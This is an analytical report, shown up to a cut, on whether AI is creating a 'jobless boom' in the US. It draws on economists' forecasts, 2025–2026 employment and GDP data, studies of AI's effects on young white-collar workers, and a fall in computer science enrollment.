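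Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives several reasons why the adjustment could fail this time. As Tawil summarizes them, earlier technologies improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left clear roles for people, such as operating the machines. AI has improved within a few years and threatens the jobs of junior workers in many fields at once, so a displaced accountant may not find openings in related professions either.

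Past adjustments also sometimes hurt workers. After the mechanized loom spread in the early 19th century, wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply. The British economy eventually produced far more jobs than it had lost in weaving, but they did little to help weavers who were already middle-aged.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers the extreme case in which AI can do all economically valuable work. He divides work into "bottleneck" tasks, without which growth would stall, and supplementary tasks, which growth does not need. As computing power expands, the economy automates every bottleneck task. Growth then comes from adding computers, and labor's share of income tends towards zero.

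People could still have jobs in such an economy, because it may never be worth using scarce computing power on some supplementary work. But their pay would depend on what it costs to replace them. If $5 of computing could do an hour of a translator's work, few employers would pay a translator much more than $5 an hour. In Restrepo's model, a growing gap between what workers earn and what the economy produces is therefore a greater danger than a lack of work.

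### The jobless recoveries after 1991 and 2001

The United States has already had periods of growth with few or no new jobs. A recession ended in March 1991, but employers had no more people on their payrolls a year later. After the next recession ended in November 2001, payroll employment kept falling until the summer of 2003, even though output was growing.

In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, Graetz and Michaels (2017) found that employment rose by more than five percentage points on average in the first two years of US recoveries in the 1970s and 1980s, but by less than one point in recoveries since the 1990s. Output also recovered more slowly in the later period, but not by enough to explain the difference.

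Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu proposed in 2012 that technology causes employment to recover slowly after recessions. Many middle-skilled jobs, such as bookkeeping or assembly work, consist of routine tasks that computers and machines can do. In their explanation, recessions destroy many of these jobs for good, and the people who held them have to find a different occupation, which takes time.

If computers caused jobless recoveries, other rich countries should have had them too, because computers spread there as well. Graetz and Michaels tested this with data on 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. In the recoveries after 1985, output grew more slowly than in earlier ones, but employment growth did not slow. Middle-skilled workers did no worse than in earlier recoveries, and neither did industries with many routine tasks or industries where robots could replace many workers.

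The United States was an exception, with slower job growth in its routine-intensive industries during recent recoveries, as Jaimovich and Siu would expect. Graetz and Michaels suggest that American companies may have used technology differently, since US multinationals gained more productivity from information technology than European ones. Longer unemployment benefits could also have slowed the return to work. IZA, a research institute that published an early version of the study, adds that weaker unions may have made it easier for employers to replace workers.

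The US had too few recoveries in this period to separate these explanations. The international results are still a good reason to doubt that technology alone was enough. They also suggest that a country's institutions could affect whether AI leads to a jobless boom.

The two recoveries show that output can grow for a year or two without new jobs, but employment eventually picked up after both, so they are poor evidence that an economy can grow for decades without adding jobs.

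### What economists expect over the next few years

For 2026, business economists expected a mild version of growth with few new jobs. The National Association for Business Economics surveyed 42 forecasters in November 2025, and their median forecast was 2% growth with sluggish employment gains, according to CP24 (2025). The forecast covered the whole economy, and nearly all of the panel expected tariffs to slow growth, so AI was not necessarily the reason for the weak job gains.

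In mid-2026, the job site Indeed surveyed a panel of forecasters who did consider AI separately. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that 52% expected AI to be at least a mild drag on US employment over the following year, while 35% expected a net gain. On average, the panel expected unemployment to rise only from 4.29% in July 2026 to 4.38% in June 2027. Many of these forecasters apparently thought AI would slow hiring without putting large numbers of people out of work.

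Economists are less certain about longer periods. In May 2026, the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of US economists whether AI would substantially increase unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. With answers weighted by each economist's confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). More than half of the panel expected AI to reduce the earning potential of many high-skilled workers. An economist can expect lower pay without expecting higher unemployment, because lower wages can keep people employed.

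The Wall Street Journal surveyed 16 economists for *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (Furman, 2026), and their answers were closer to the Axios headline. Chandar, who took part, writes that everyone expected AI to raise productivity. Five expected a net loss of jobs, eight expected no change and two expected growth, so 13 of the 15 who answered the jobs question expected higher productivity without a net gain in jobs.

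Most of the economists who answered "no change" were probably not predicting a jobless boom. Chandar thinks these colleagues meant a very small or very uncertain effect. Even if AI has no effect on the number of jobs, employment can still grow as the population does. The question also had no time frame, and Chandar had about 50 years in mind.

Chandar was one of the five who predicted a loss, but he doesn't expect a shortage of work. Higher wages give people a reason to work more, but they also make free time easier to afford. Income from shares or government payments makes free time easier to afford without adding a reason to work. Chandar expects AI to make people rich enough, partly through such income, that more of them will choose not to work. This would also be a jobless boom, but not the kind that worries most poll respondents. It depends on ordinary people receiving part of the gains,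 and Chandar acknowledges that inequality could rise sharply.

### How much could AI raise productivity?

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ by a factor of more than 20. The Forecasting Research Institute reviews several, including those by Acemoglu, the Wharton Budget Model and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, based on experiments with AI-assisted consultants, data analysts and managers.

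| Estimate | Published figure | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points a year | 0.07 points |
| Wharton Budget Model | 1.5% by 2035 | About 0.15 points |
| OECD | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | 0.4 to 1.3 points |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 20% over ten years | About 1.8 points |

The estimates use slightly different measures of productivity, so the comparison is rough. The gain Acemoglu estimates would barely show up in employment data. An extra 1.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year would more than offset the 1.5% job growth in the first example above if output grew no faster than before.

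The highest estimate is the product of three numbers. AI can automate 19.9% of tasks, it raises productivity in those tasks by 175.1%, and labor accounts for 57% of costs:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.20

This calculation keeps the mix of tasks in the economy fixed, so it leaves out the new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo consider very important. It also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up research, which could make the true figure higher. Acemoglu made his estimate in 2024, when he judged that most tasks exposed to AI were of low value or could not yet be automated reliably. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so his figure now looks too low unless companies are very slow to adopt them.

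*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the wide range of growth forecasts largely to different assumptions about technology. AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most work at least as well as people, whereas most economists don't. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, however, people disagreed about the economic effects of AI even when they were given the same description of future AI systems. Their different views on those effects contributed more to the disagreement between their forecasts than their different views on how fast AI will progress.

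The two findings are compatible. Published studies reach different results because they assume very different technologies. But even if economists came to expect AGI, they would still disagree about how quickly companies would use it and what would happen to workers.

### Forecasts to 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey has the most detailed numbers on growth and work. Its final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, and 38 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. They forecast outcomes both for the world as they expected it to be and for a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

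The table shows the median forecasts for annual GDP growth in the late 2040s and for labor force participation in 2050. Participation was 62.6% at the beginning of 2025.

| Group | GDP growth, expected | GDP growth, rapid AI | Participation, expected | Participation, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
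| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

All four groups expected faster growth and lower labor force participation if AI advances rapidly, the combination in Axios's headline. But economists on average gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance, compared with 47.4% for a moderate scenario and 38.6% for a slow one. The survey ended in February 2026, and economists might find rapid progress more likely now.

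Economists expected only modest growth from powerful AI mainly because companies take a long time to adopt new technology. Electrification and personal computers took decades to show up in productivity figures. The economists also mentioned aging, lower immigration, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

A forecast of about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 also comes from the survey. Economists expected labor force participation to fall to 59.2% in the slow scenario and to 55.0% in the rapid one. With about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, that 4.2-point difference is roughly 11 million people, which the Forecasting Research Institute rounds down to 10 million. These people would be in the labor force if AI progressed slowly. Some might have lost a job and given up looking, but others might have retired early on their investments.

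Even the economists' main forecast comes close to a jobless boom. The labor force is now about 167 million, with participation at 62%. If participation falls to 58.3% by 2050, the population aged 16 and over has to grow by more than 6% just to keep the labor force at that size. If the population grows less, the economy would expand by about 2.5% a year with fewer people working or looking for work. Participation would fall nearly as far in the slow scenario, so most of the decline must come from aging and other trends rather than AI.

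Opinions within each group varied widely. Economists as a group saw about a one in seven chance that participation would drop below 45% by 2050 if AI advances rapidly. That would mean tens of millions of people leaving the labor force. The economists who took part may not be typical, because few of the thousands of experts invited accepted. They were younger and more often European than those invited. The Forecasting Research Institute weighted the responses by experience and region to correct for this.

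Some heads of AI companies expect much faster change. In 2025, Amodei suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. He knows more than most economists about what future AI systems will be able to do, but much less about how employers and workers adjust. Fewer than one in ten of the Clark Center's economists agreed that there would be a "substantial" increase in unemployment in ten years.

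### Experts and the public

Members of the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey were slightly more optimistic about labor force participation than the economists. This can be consistent with national polls in which around seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, because those polls measure only the direction of the change. Someone who expects participation to slip by two points because of AI and someone who expects mass unemployment would both choose "fewer jobs".

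The public sample was also unusual because its members had signed up to an online research platform and saw historical data before making their forecasts. Someone who learns that participation has barely moved in decades may hesitate to predict a collapse.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the public with experts more directly, using surveys from August to October 2024. Its experts were people in the US who had written for or presented at an AI conference, so they knew the technology but were mostly not economists. They also had a stake in it, and 76% thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally.

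| Expectation for the next 20 years | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| AI will make little difference to the number of jobs | 33% | 14% |
| AI will lead to more jobs | 19% | 5% |

Experts were far more hopeful about the economy than about jobs. Twice as many expected fewer jobs as expected more. Experts were also more pessimistic than the public about some occupations: 62% expected fewer truck drivers, compared with 33% of US adults.

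AI experts were therefore more likely than the public to expect AI to help the economy without adding jobs. Among the experts, 69% expected AI to help the economy, and 72% expected it to lead to fewer jobs or make little difference. These shares add up to 141%, so if the same experts answered both questions, at least 41% must have expected both. Among US adults, the share could not have been higher than 21%, because no more than that expected AI to help the economy.

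Most of the public had a bleaker view than the one in Axios's headline. They expected AI to eliminate jobs, and few were confident that it would make people more productive. Without higher productivity, it is hard to see how AI could keep the economy growing with fewer workers. Some respondents may have taken "more productive" to describe workers who keep their jobs, not companies that replace them. If they didn't, many Americans expected automation to eliminate jobs without the productivity gains that usually lead employers to automate.

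## Was AI producing growth without jobs by late 2026?

AI was partly responsible for growth without jobs by late 2026. In the third quarter, the US economy grew quickly while employers added few jobs, which is close to the jobless boom in Axios's headline. AI added to the growth mainly through companies' heavy spending on data centers and computers. It probably also reduced hiring in some office jobs, especially for young people, but that effect looks too small to explain most of the weakness in hiring.

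### KPMG's "jobless boom"

Berkowitz writes that people often criticize the AI boom as jobless, and he links to an issue of KPMG's newsletter, Economic Compass. The issue, *Rising tide fails to lift all boats* (Swonk, 2025), is subtitled "A jobless boom". In it, Diane Swonk, KPMG's chief economist in the US, described an economy that was growing with the help of AI but generating few jobs.

She wrote that the AI boom was "not the primary driver" of the weak labor market, and listed uncertainty, cuts to the federal workforce, frozen federal funding, tariffs and curbs on immigration as factors. In her account, AI helps explain the boom, but other factors mostly explain why it was jobless, a distinction missing from Berkowitz's sentence.

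The label "growth without jobs" fitted 2025 well. Output grew at a 4% annual rate in the second quarter, but payroll employment showed little net change between April and November, and unemployment reached 4.6% (Calculated Risk, 2025, *November Employment Report*). In *January Economic Compass* (Swonk, 2026), KPMG again blamed changes in trade and immigration policy for rising unemployment. Unemployment then fell during 2026, so the label needs checking against newer figures.

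### Growth and productivity

GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% after inflation from July to September 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That was almost twice the 2.2% of the previous quarter. Growth had been erratic, though. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that it was 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth, when a government shutdown held back output. One fast quarter after several slower ones is weak evidence of a lasting boom.

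Productivity in businesses outside farming also grew quickly, at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The government published that figure before it raised its estimate of GDP growth by 0.9 points, so the next productivity estimate will probably be higher.

Productivity growth over a full year is a better guide than quarterly growth, which jumps around. It was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This is close to the average since the Second World War and higher than in the 2010s. It would be enough to hold back hiring if output grew by 2% or 3% a year, but it is too slow to suggest that AI is replacing workers across the economy. Manufacturing productivity grew at a rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter.

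### Job growth

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The survey of employers can't measure such small changes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *The Employment Situation* (2026), its report for October, that a monthly change must be about 122,000 to be statistically significant. The true figure for November could easily be a gain of 50,000.

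The estimates also change as more employers reply. The bureau's figure for September went from 29,000 new jobs to 60,000 and then, in the November report, to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The October figure went from 165,000 to 144,000.

Averages are more reliable than single months. In the third quarter, employers cut about 9,000 jobs in July (a figure implied by the bureau's three-month averages), then added 186,000 in August and 3,000 in September. Employment therefore grew by an average of 60,000 jobs a month, or a little under 0.5% a year, while output grew at a rate of 4.3%.

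Payrolls grew by an average of 67,000 a month over the 12 months before November, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls* (2026). A month earlier, the bureau had put the 12-month average at 48,000. The average rose because October 2025, when many federal workers left under a buyout program and payrolls fell by 140,000, was no longer included, not because hiring had improved.

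The economy did add about 800,000 jobs in a year, but that is only 0.5% of all jobs and less than half of the roughly two million that employers added in 2024.

Companies also got more hours from their existing staff. Total private-sector hours rose by 1.3% between October 2025 and October 2026, while the average working week rose by 0.6%, from 34.2 to 34.4 hours. Longer weeks therefore account for nearly half of the extra hours, although this is a rough estimate because the weekly figures are rounded.

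### Low unemployment with little hiring

Unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.6% a year earlier, despite weak hiring. Unemployment can be low even when it is hard to find work.

A labor force of 1,000 people with 40 unemployed has an unemployment rate of 4%. In a busy labor market, 30 people might lose or leave a job each month while 30 unemployed people find one. In a slow market, both numbers might be 10. The unemployment rate stays the same in both markets, but an unemployed person's chance of finding work within the month is 75% in the busy market and 25% in the slow one.

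The US job market appeared slow in late 2026. Weekly claims for unemployment benefits stayed below 200,000 for a month in the autumn, which has rarely happened since the 1960s, according to Brown and Rothschild. Yet 27.6% of unemployed people in October had been out of work for at least 27 weeks. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" job market and expect it to last another year.

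The labor force also shrank, by about 178,000 people in November and one million over the year, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). The number of unemployed people fell by roughly one million, from about 7.9 million (4.6% of a labor force of about 171.5 million) to 6.9 million. By this measure, the number of people with a job barely changed, and unemployment fell because people were no longer counted in the labor force.

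This measure comes from a survey of households, which is less precise than the survey of employers. The household survey also gets new population estimates every January, and the government doesn't normally revise earlier months to match, so part of the one-million drop may reflect the new estimates rather than a real change. There is little sign that people gave up hope of finding work. In October, 448,000 people were not looking for work because they believed there was none for them, about as many as in August.

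Economists drew opposite conclusions from the November report. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called it "awesomely strong" because an economy in which nearly everyone who wants a job has one can't create many more. But if employers were competing hard for scarce workers, pay should be rising quickly. Hourly wages grew by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so the average worker's hourly pay bought less than it had a year earlier. Demand for workers seems to have weakened along with the supply.

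### How many new jobs does the country need?

Break-even job growth is the number of new jobs a month that keeps the unemployment rate steady as the labor force changes. In November 2025, Swonk put it at 30,000 to 60,000. Employers added an average of 67,000 jobs a month over the following year, slightly above that range, which fits with falling unemployment.

A rough formula shows where such a number comes from:

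break-even = (1 − unemployment rate) × (participation rate × monthly population growth + population × monthly change in participation rate)

Between September and October 2026, the population aged 16 and over grew by 128,000, to 275.7 million. Participation was 61.9% and unemployment was 4.1%. If participation stays the same, the country needs about 76,000 more people in work each month to keep unemployment steady.

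Aging lowers break-even job growth, because retired people are still part of the population but no longer need jobs. If aging reduces labor force participation by 0.2 percentage points a year, slightly faster than the economists' forecasts for 2050 imply, it removes about 46,000 people a month from the labor force. Break-even job growth then falls to about 32,000 a month.

Lower immigration reduces break-even job growth by slowing population growth. If 600,000 fewer adults arrived each year, and they would have worked at the average rate, break-even would fall by another 30,000 jobs a month, to almost zero. Even November's loss of 6,000 jobs would then hardly affect unemployment. The equivalent payroll figures are a little lower because payroll employment leaves out farm workers and many self-employed people.

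"Jobless" is an ambiguous criticism of growth when the labor force has stopped growing, because an economy that adds no jobs may still employ just as large a share of the people who want work.

### How much of the growth came from AI?

AI investment accounted for a large part of economic growth, though probably not most of it. Business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). These are first estimates, and the government later revised the investment figures upwards.

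Much of the equipment is imported, and imports don't add to GDP. If spending on computers equals 2.5% of GDP, growth of 37.4% in that spending would add about 0.9 percentage points to GDP growth. If 70% of the computers were imported, it would add only 0.3 points. The economist James Hamilton makes the same point in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), calling AI investment "gangbuster" but its net contribution "more modest". This fits the official data, which show that spending by consumers and companies, including investment, grew at a rate of 5.8%, much faster than GDP, and that imports also rose.

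Consumer spending contributed more to growth than business investment did. It accounts for about two-thirds of GDP and grew at 3.8% in the first estimate, adding around 2.6 points to GDP growth. All business investment, at about a seventh of GDP, added roughly 1.8 points before subtracting imports, and not all of it was for AI. AI may still have raised consumer spending indirectly, because rising technology shares made their owners feel richer. Swonk cites an Oxford Economics estimate that gains in wealth added 0.3% to consumer spending in 2024.

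AI's share of growth can look much larger when growth is weak. Swonk estimates that AI investment added between 0.5 and 1.1 percentage points to growth in the first half of 2025, when growth averaged 1.6%, so AI accounted for between a third and two-thirds of the total. If AI had added the same amount to growth of 4.3%, its share would have been between an eighth and a quarter.

Housing investment fell at a 3.3% rate in the third quarter. Rainey partly blames data centers for crowding out home building, while Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, blames high mortgage rates.

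### Layoffs and construction jobs

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Goldman also estimated that construction jobs linked to data centers were 319,000 above their normal trend. The difference between these figures does not show that AI has created 111,000 jobs.

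The layoff figure is a running total of announcements, while the construction figure is an estimate of how many extra jobs existed at one time. Many of the people affected by the layoffs will have found other work, and the construction jobs will disappear as companies finish their data centers, as the Chinese financial news site CFi points out in its summary of the report. Some of the extra electricians and builders would otherwise have been building houses. Total construction employment fell by 3,000 in October and rose by 8,000 in November, which doesn't look like an industry-wide building boom.

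Either way, the layoffs are too few to explain the weak job growth. They average about 5,000 a month over 42 months, while employers across the economy lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. Goldman has also not shown how it counts them, according to *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026).

Companies' explanations for layoffs can overstate or understate AI's role. A chief executive who has hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. A company may also dismiss staff to pay for AI, even though no AI system takes over their work. Swonk notes that tariffs were squeezing profits, which pushed companies to use more technology. Layoffs that result from this are hard to attribute to either tariffs or technology. AI's effect can also go unreported, since a company that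 stops hiring graduates because AI can do their work has no layoff to announce.

The timing is another reason for doubt. Employers cited AI more than any other reason for job cuts in the spring of 2026, but in October they attributed only about 1,200 layoffs to it (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). CFi reports that companies now mostly cite market and economic conditions. AI systems did not become less capable over the summer, so companies may have finished a round of cuts or changed what they tell the public.

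Surveying workers avoids this problem but creates others. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,250 workers in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% reported a promotion they linked to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026).

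Taken literally, these shares mean that about five million people lost a job to AI and about ten million found one, numbers far above anything in the official data. All the respondents were employed, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), so the survey missed anyone who lost a job to AI and was still looking for another. People also have to guess why they were dismissed or promoted, and they may be more willing to credit their AI skills for a success than to accept that software replaced them.

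The lack of a layoff wave doesn't prove that AI is unable to replace many people. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found companies have tended to put off automation layoffs until recessions. This agrees with Jaimovich and Siu's explanation of jobless recoveries. If they are right, AI's effect on jobs should be hardest to see in a year of fast growth.

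### White-collar jobs that never appeared

If AI mainly stops companies from hiring, there should be fewer jobs than there would have been without it. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the organization RAISE US tries to measure that shortfall. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

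The size of the gap depends on how fast white-collar employment is assumed to have grown otherwise. The shortfall is 4.5% after about seven years, so it would disappear if that assumed growth were just 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points a year slower than before. An aging population and lower immigration could easily cause part of such a slowdown. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree as other possible causes.

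We can still use their figure as a rough upper limit. If the whole gap had opened steadily since April 2023 and AI had caused all of it, AI would have removed about 36,000 jobs a month. Without AI, employers would have added about 103,000 jobs a month over the past year instead of 67,000. That is still far below the roughly 170,000 a month added in 2024, so something besides AI must also be holding back hiring.

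Professional and business services, a category that includes lawyers, consultants and many programmers, added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026. But the information sector, which includes software publishing and media, lost 33,000 in three months.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab. They use records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of American workers, and sort occupations by how much of the work AI can do. For each age group, they compare employment in the most and least exposed occupations since late 2022. They make this comparison within the same companies, so a bad year for one company as a whole can't produce the result.

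A 2025 study found a 13% drop in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming, accounting and customer service. Older workers in the same occupations did better, which Swonk attributes to knowledge they gained on the job. By August 2026, the gap for young workers had reached about 19%, according to Faisal.

The 19% is a relative figure, so it doesn't mean that AI eliminated one in five of these jobs. A 10% fall in employment in exposed occupations and an 11% rise in the comparison group would also produce a gap of about 19%. Some young people who would otherwise have become programmers may be working as nurses or electricians instead, in which case total employment has fallen by much less.

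Even if none of these young workers had found other jobs, the effect on total employment would be modest, though the shortfall could be disastrous for a graduating class. Suppose three million people aged 22 to 25 would normally work in these occupations. A 19% shortfall would be 570,000 people, or about 0.35% of everyone employed in the US.

Critics mainly object to the starting date. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when interest rates were rising fast and technology companies were beginning to reverse their pandemic hiring. Swonk notes that the large technology companies lost market value and laid off staff at about the same time, which makes it hard to tell correlation from causation. A company that had hired too many programmers would stop recruiting beginners first, with or without AI.

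But the pandemic hiring spree ended years ago, so its effect should be fading. Instead, the gap among young workers grew between the two versions of the Stanford study, while AI systems improved greatly. This is the best reason to think AI caused at least part of the gap. Job advertisements also fit this explanation. According to Irwin and Brown, the share of entry-level positions in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021 in the year to June 2026, while the share in the whole economy hardly changed.

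The Yale Budget Lab, a research center, looked for a wider effect by measuring how quickly the mix of occupations changes. Its index is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the mix of an earlier date. In October 2025 the lab found no clear disruption. The mix had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than when the internet spread in the 1990s, and the change had begun before ChatGPT existed.

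The two findings don't conflict. The Yale index covers all workers, so a sharp fall among 22-year-olds in a few occupations would hardly move it. It also can't detect companies hiring fewer people in every occupation at once, and it describes 2025, before another year of rapid progress in AI.

In August 2026, Goldman considered AI's effects "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October it was warning that they had spread from technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to Wilkins. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that people who lose their jobs in exposed occupations take about five weeks longer to find a new one, with workers aged 35 and over hit hardest.

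The wider literature has no settled answer. In *AI & Jobs*, the advocacy group TechEquity reviewed 28 of the studies that journalists cite most often and classified 13 as finding that AI is causing, or will cause, significant job displacement. Studies that only predict displacement can't help explain the hiring figures for 2026. TechEquity also warns that some of the most cited studies rely only on data from AI companies.

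### Other explanations for weak hiring

The rival causes should leave different traces in the data, because each one affects different workers and industries.

| Possible cause | Where it should show up | What the 2026 data show |
|---|---|---|
| Lower immigration and aging | A smaller labor force, low unemployment and rising pay | The first two, but pay is falling behind prices |
| High interest rates | Housing and other industries that depend on borrowing | Housing investment is falling |
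| Tariffs | Manufacturing, transport and retail | Manufacturing has added 101,000 jobs since December 2025; transport and retail lost jobs in November |
| Earlier over-hiring | Technology and office jobs, with a fading effect | White-collar jobs are below trend, but the gap for young workers is growing |
| AI | Exposed occupations, especially beginners, with a growing effect | This pattern, on a small scale |

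The fall in the labor force is the clearest of these signs. Lower immigration and an aging population can explain why so few new jobs were enough to lower unemployment, but not why employers showed so little interest in raising pay, so demand for workers must have been weak too. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

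Tariffs look less important than they did in 2025, since manufacturing is growing again, but the AI boom may be hiding some of the damage from them. Computer and electronics makers added 7,000 of the 19,000 new factory jobs in October.

The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. Payrolls stalled in the spring of 2025, when the government was raising tariffs, restricting immigration and cutting its own workforce. Even at the end of 2026, after another year and a half of AI progress, only 25% of US companies were using AI, according to CFi. The rest are very unlikely to have replaced staff with it, though they may have lost customers to companies that use it.

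### Were the respondents right?

The economy of late 2026 looked much like the one in Axios's headline, and respondents to the October poll who described what they saw around them would have given roughly the answers Axios reports. But the poll was about AI's future effects. Optimists about growth already have some support, because AI investment is adding to GDP.

Whether respondents were right about jobs depends on the poll statement's exact wording, which Axios left unclear. If the statement was that AI will create additional jobs, the people who rejected it were too pessimistic, since data centers alone have already employed hundreds of thousands of builders. If it was that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates, the answer depends on how many people companies didn't hire because of AI.

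Goldman's two figures imply that AI has so far created 111,000 more jobs than it has eliminated. That gain would disappear if AI were responsible for just over 7% of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, assuming that none of the 208,000 layoffs are already included in that gap. If all of them are included, the share would be about 21%. Neither share seems far-fetched given what has happened to young workers, although this calculation leaves out any jobs that AI has created outside construction.

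Roughly seven in ten Americans told Pew and Gallup that AI will reduce the number of jobs over the next 10 or 20 years. Total employment has not fallen so far, but that doesn't contradict a forecast that extends well beyond 2026.

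## What does the expectation change?

Fear of job losses has probably changed what some students choose to study. Computer science enrollment fell by more than 12% in fall 2026, after years of rapid growth. The fear's effect on what people want from government is harder to show, because many Americans who aren't seriously worried about their own jobs also want stricter rules for AI. AI was prominent in the November 2026 midterm elections, but much of the campaigning on AI was about data centers rather than jobs.

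### Fewer computer science students

The number of undergraduates studying computer and information science dropped by 12.4% at four-year colleges and 12.3% at two-year colleges between fall 2025 and fall 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total undergraduate enrollment rose by 0.6%, so the drop was not part of a general decline in enrollment. The number of students in health majors grew by 6.2% at four-year colleges.

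Enrollment in four-year computer science programs rose from 148,886 in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024, then dropped to 206,442 in 2025, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026). A further 12.4% fall would bring it to about 181,000, roughly a fifth below the peak but still a fifth above 2018. This is only an estimate, because the 12.4% covers just the colleges that report every year.

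The drop among new students was probably sharper than the totals show. Only about a quarter of the students in a four-year program are new each year. If nobody dropped out or changed majors, a 12.4% fall in a single year would mean the entering class was half the size of the class that had just graduated. More likely, some students who had already started also left. Damia Sargent, who began a computer science degree at a small college in Salt Lake City in 2023, told MarketWatch that about half of her class had dropped it within three quarters. She graduated in 2026 and was working as a cashier while looking for a job as a web developer.

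The timing only loosely fits AI as the cause of this. In 2023, three quarters of Americans already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, yet computer science enrollment kept growing until 2024. By 2025, technology companies had announced large job cuts and AI had become much better at writing code. Students may have reacted more to the job market they could see than to forecasts about AI.

Students also choose a major based on the prospects of one occupation, not the total number of jobs. A student who expects AI to create millions of jobs may still avoid programming, and someone who expects mass job losses may study computer science hoping to build the AI. The enrollment figures are therefore better evidence of pessimism about programming than of belief in a jobless boom.

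Graduate enrollment in computer science fell by 10.4%, but other causes are stronger there. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions affordability and limits on federal graduate loans as well as uncertainty about AI. Master's enrollment in all subjects fell by 3.7%. If computer science would have fallen by that much anyway, the other 6.7 points of its decline need a separate explanation.

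A year earlier, the number of new full-time graduate students in science, engineering and health had already dropped by about 10% (Quinn, 2026, *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*). Fear that AI will take programming jobs can't explain a drop across so many fields.

People often change their opinions without changing what they do. *Americans may have soured on college* (Barshay, 2026) points out that college enrollment has stayed steady while opinion of college has worsened. The fall in undergraduate computer science enrollment is striking by comparison, even if AI is only part of the reason.

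### Could the fear fulfil itself?

If enough students avoid computer science, there will be fewer young programmers even if AI can't do their work. Aaron Reed, who runs Sargent's former college, thinks falling enrollment and a recovery in demand "could eventually create a shortage of qualified graduates". He has an interest in saying so, but his reasoning is sound.

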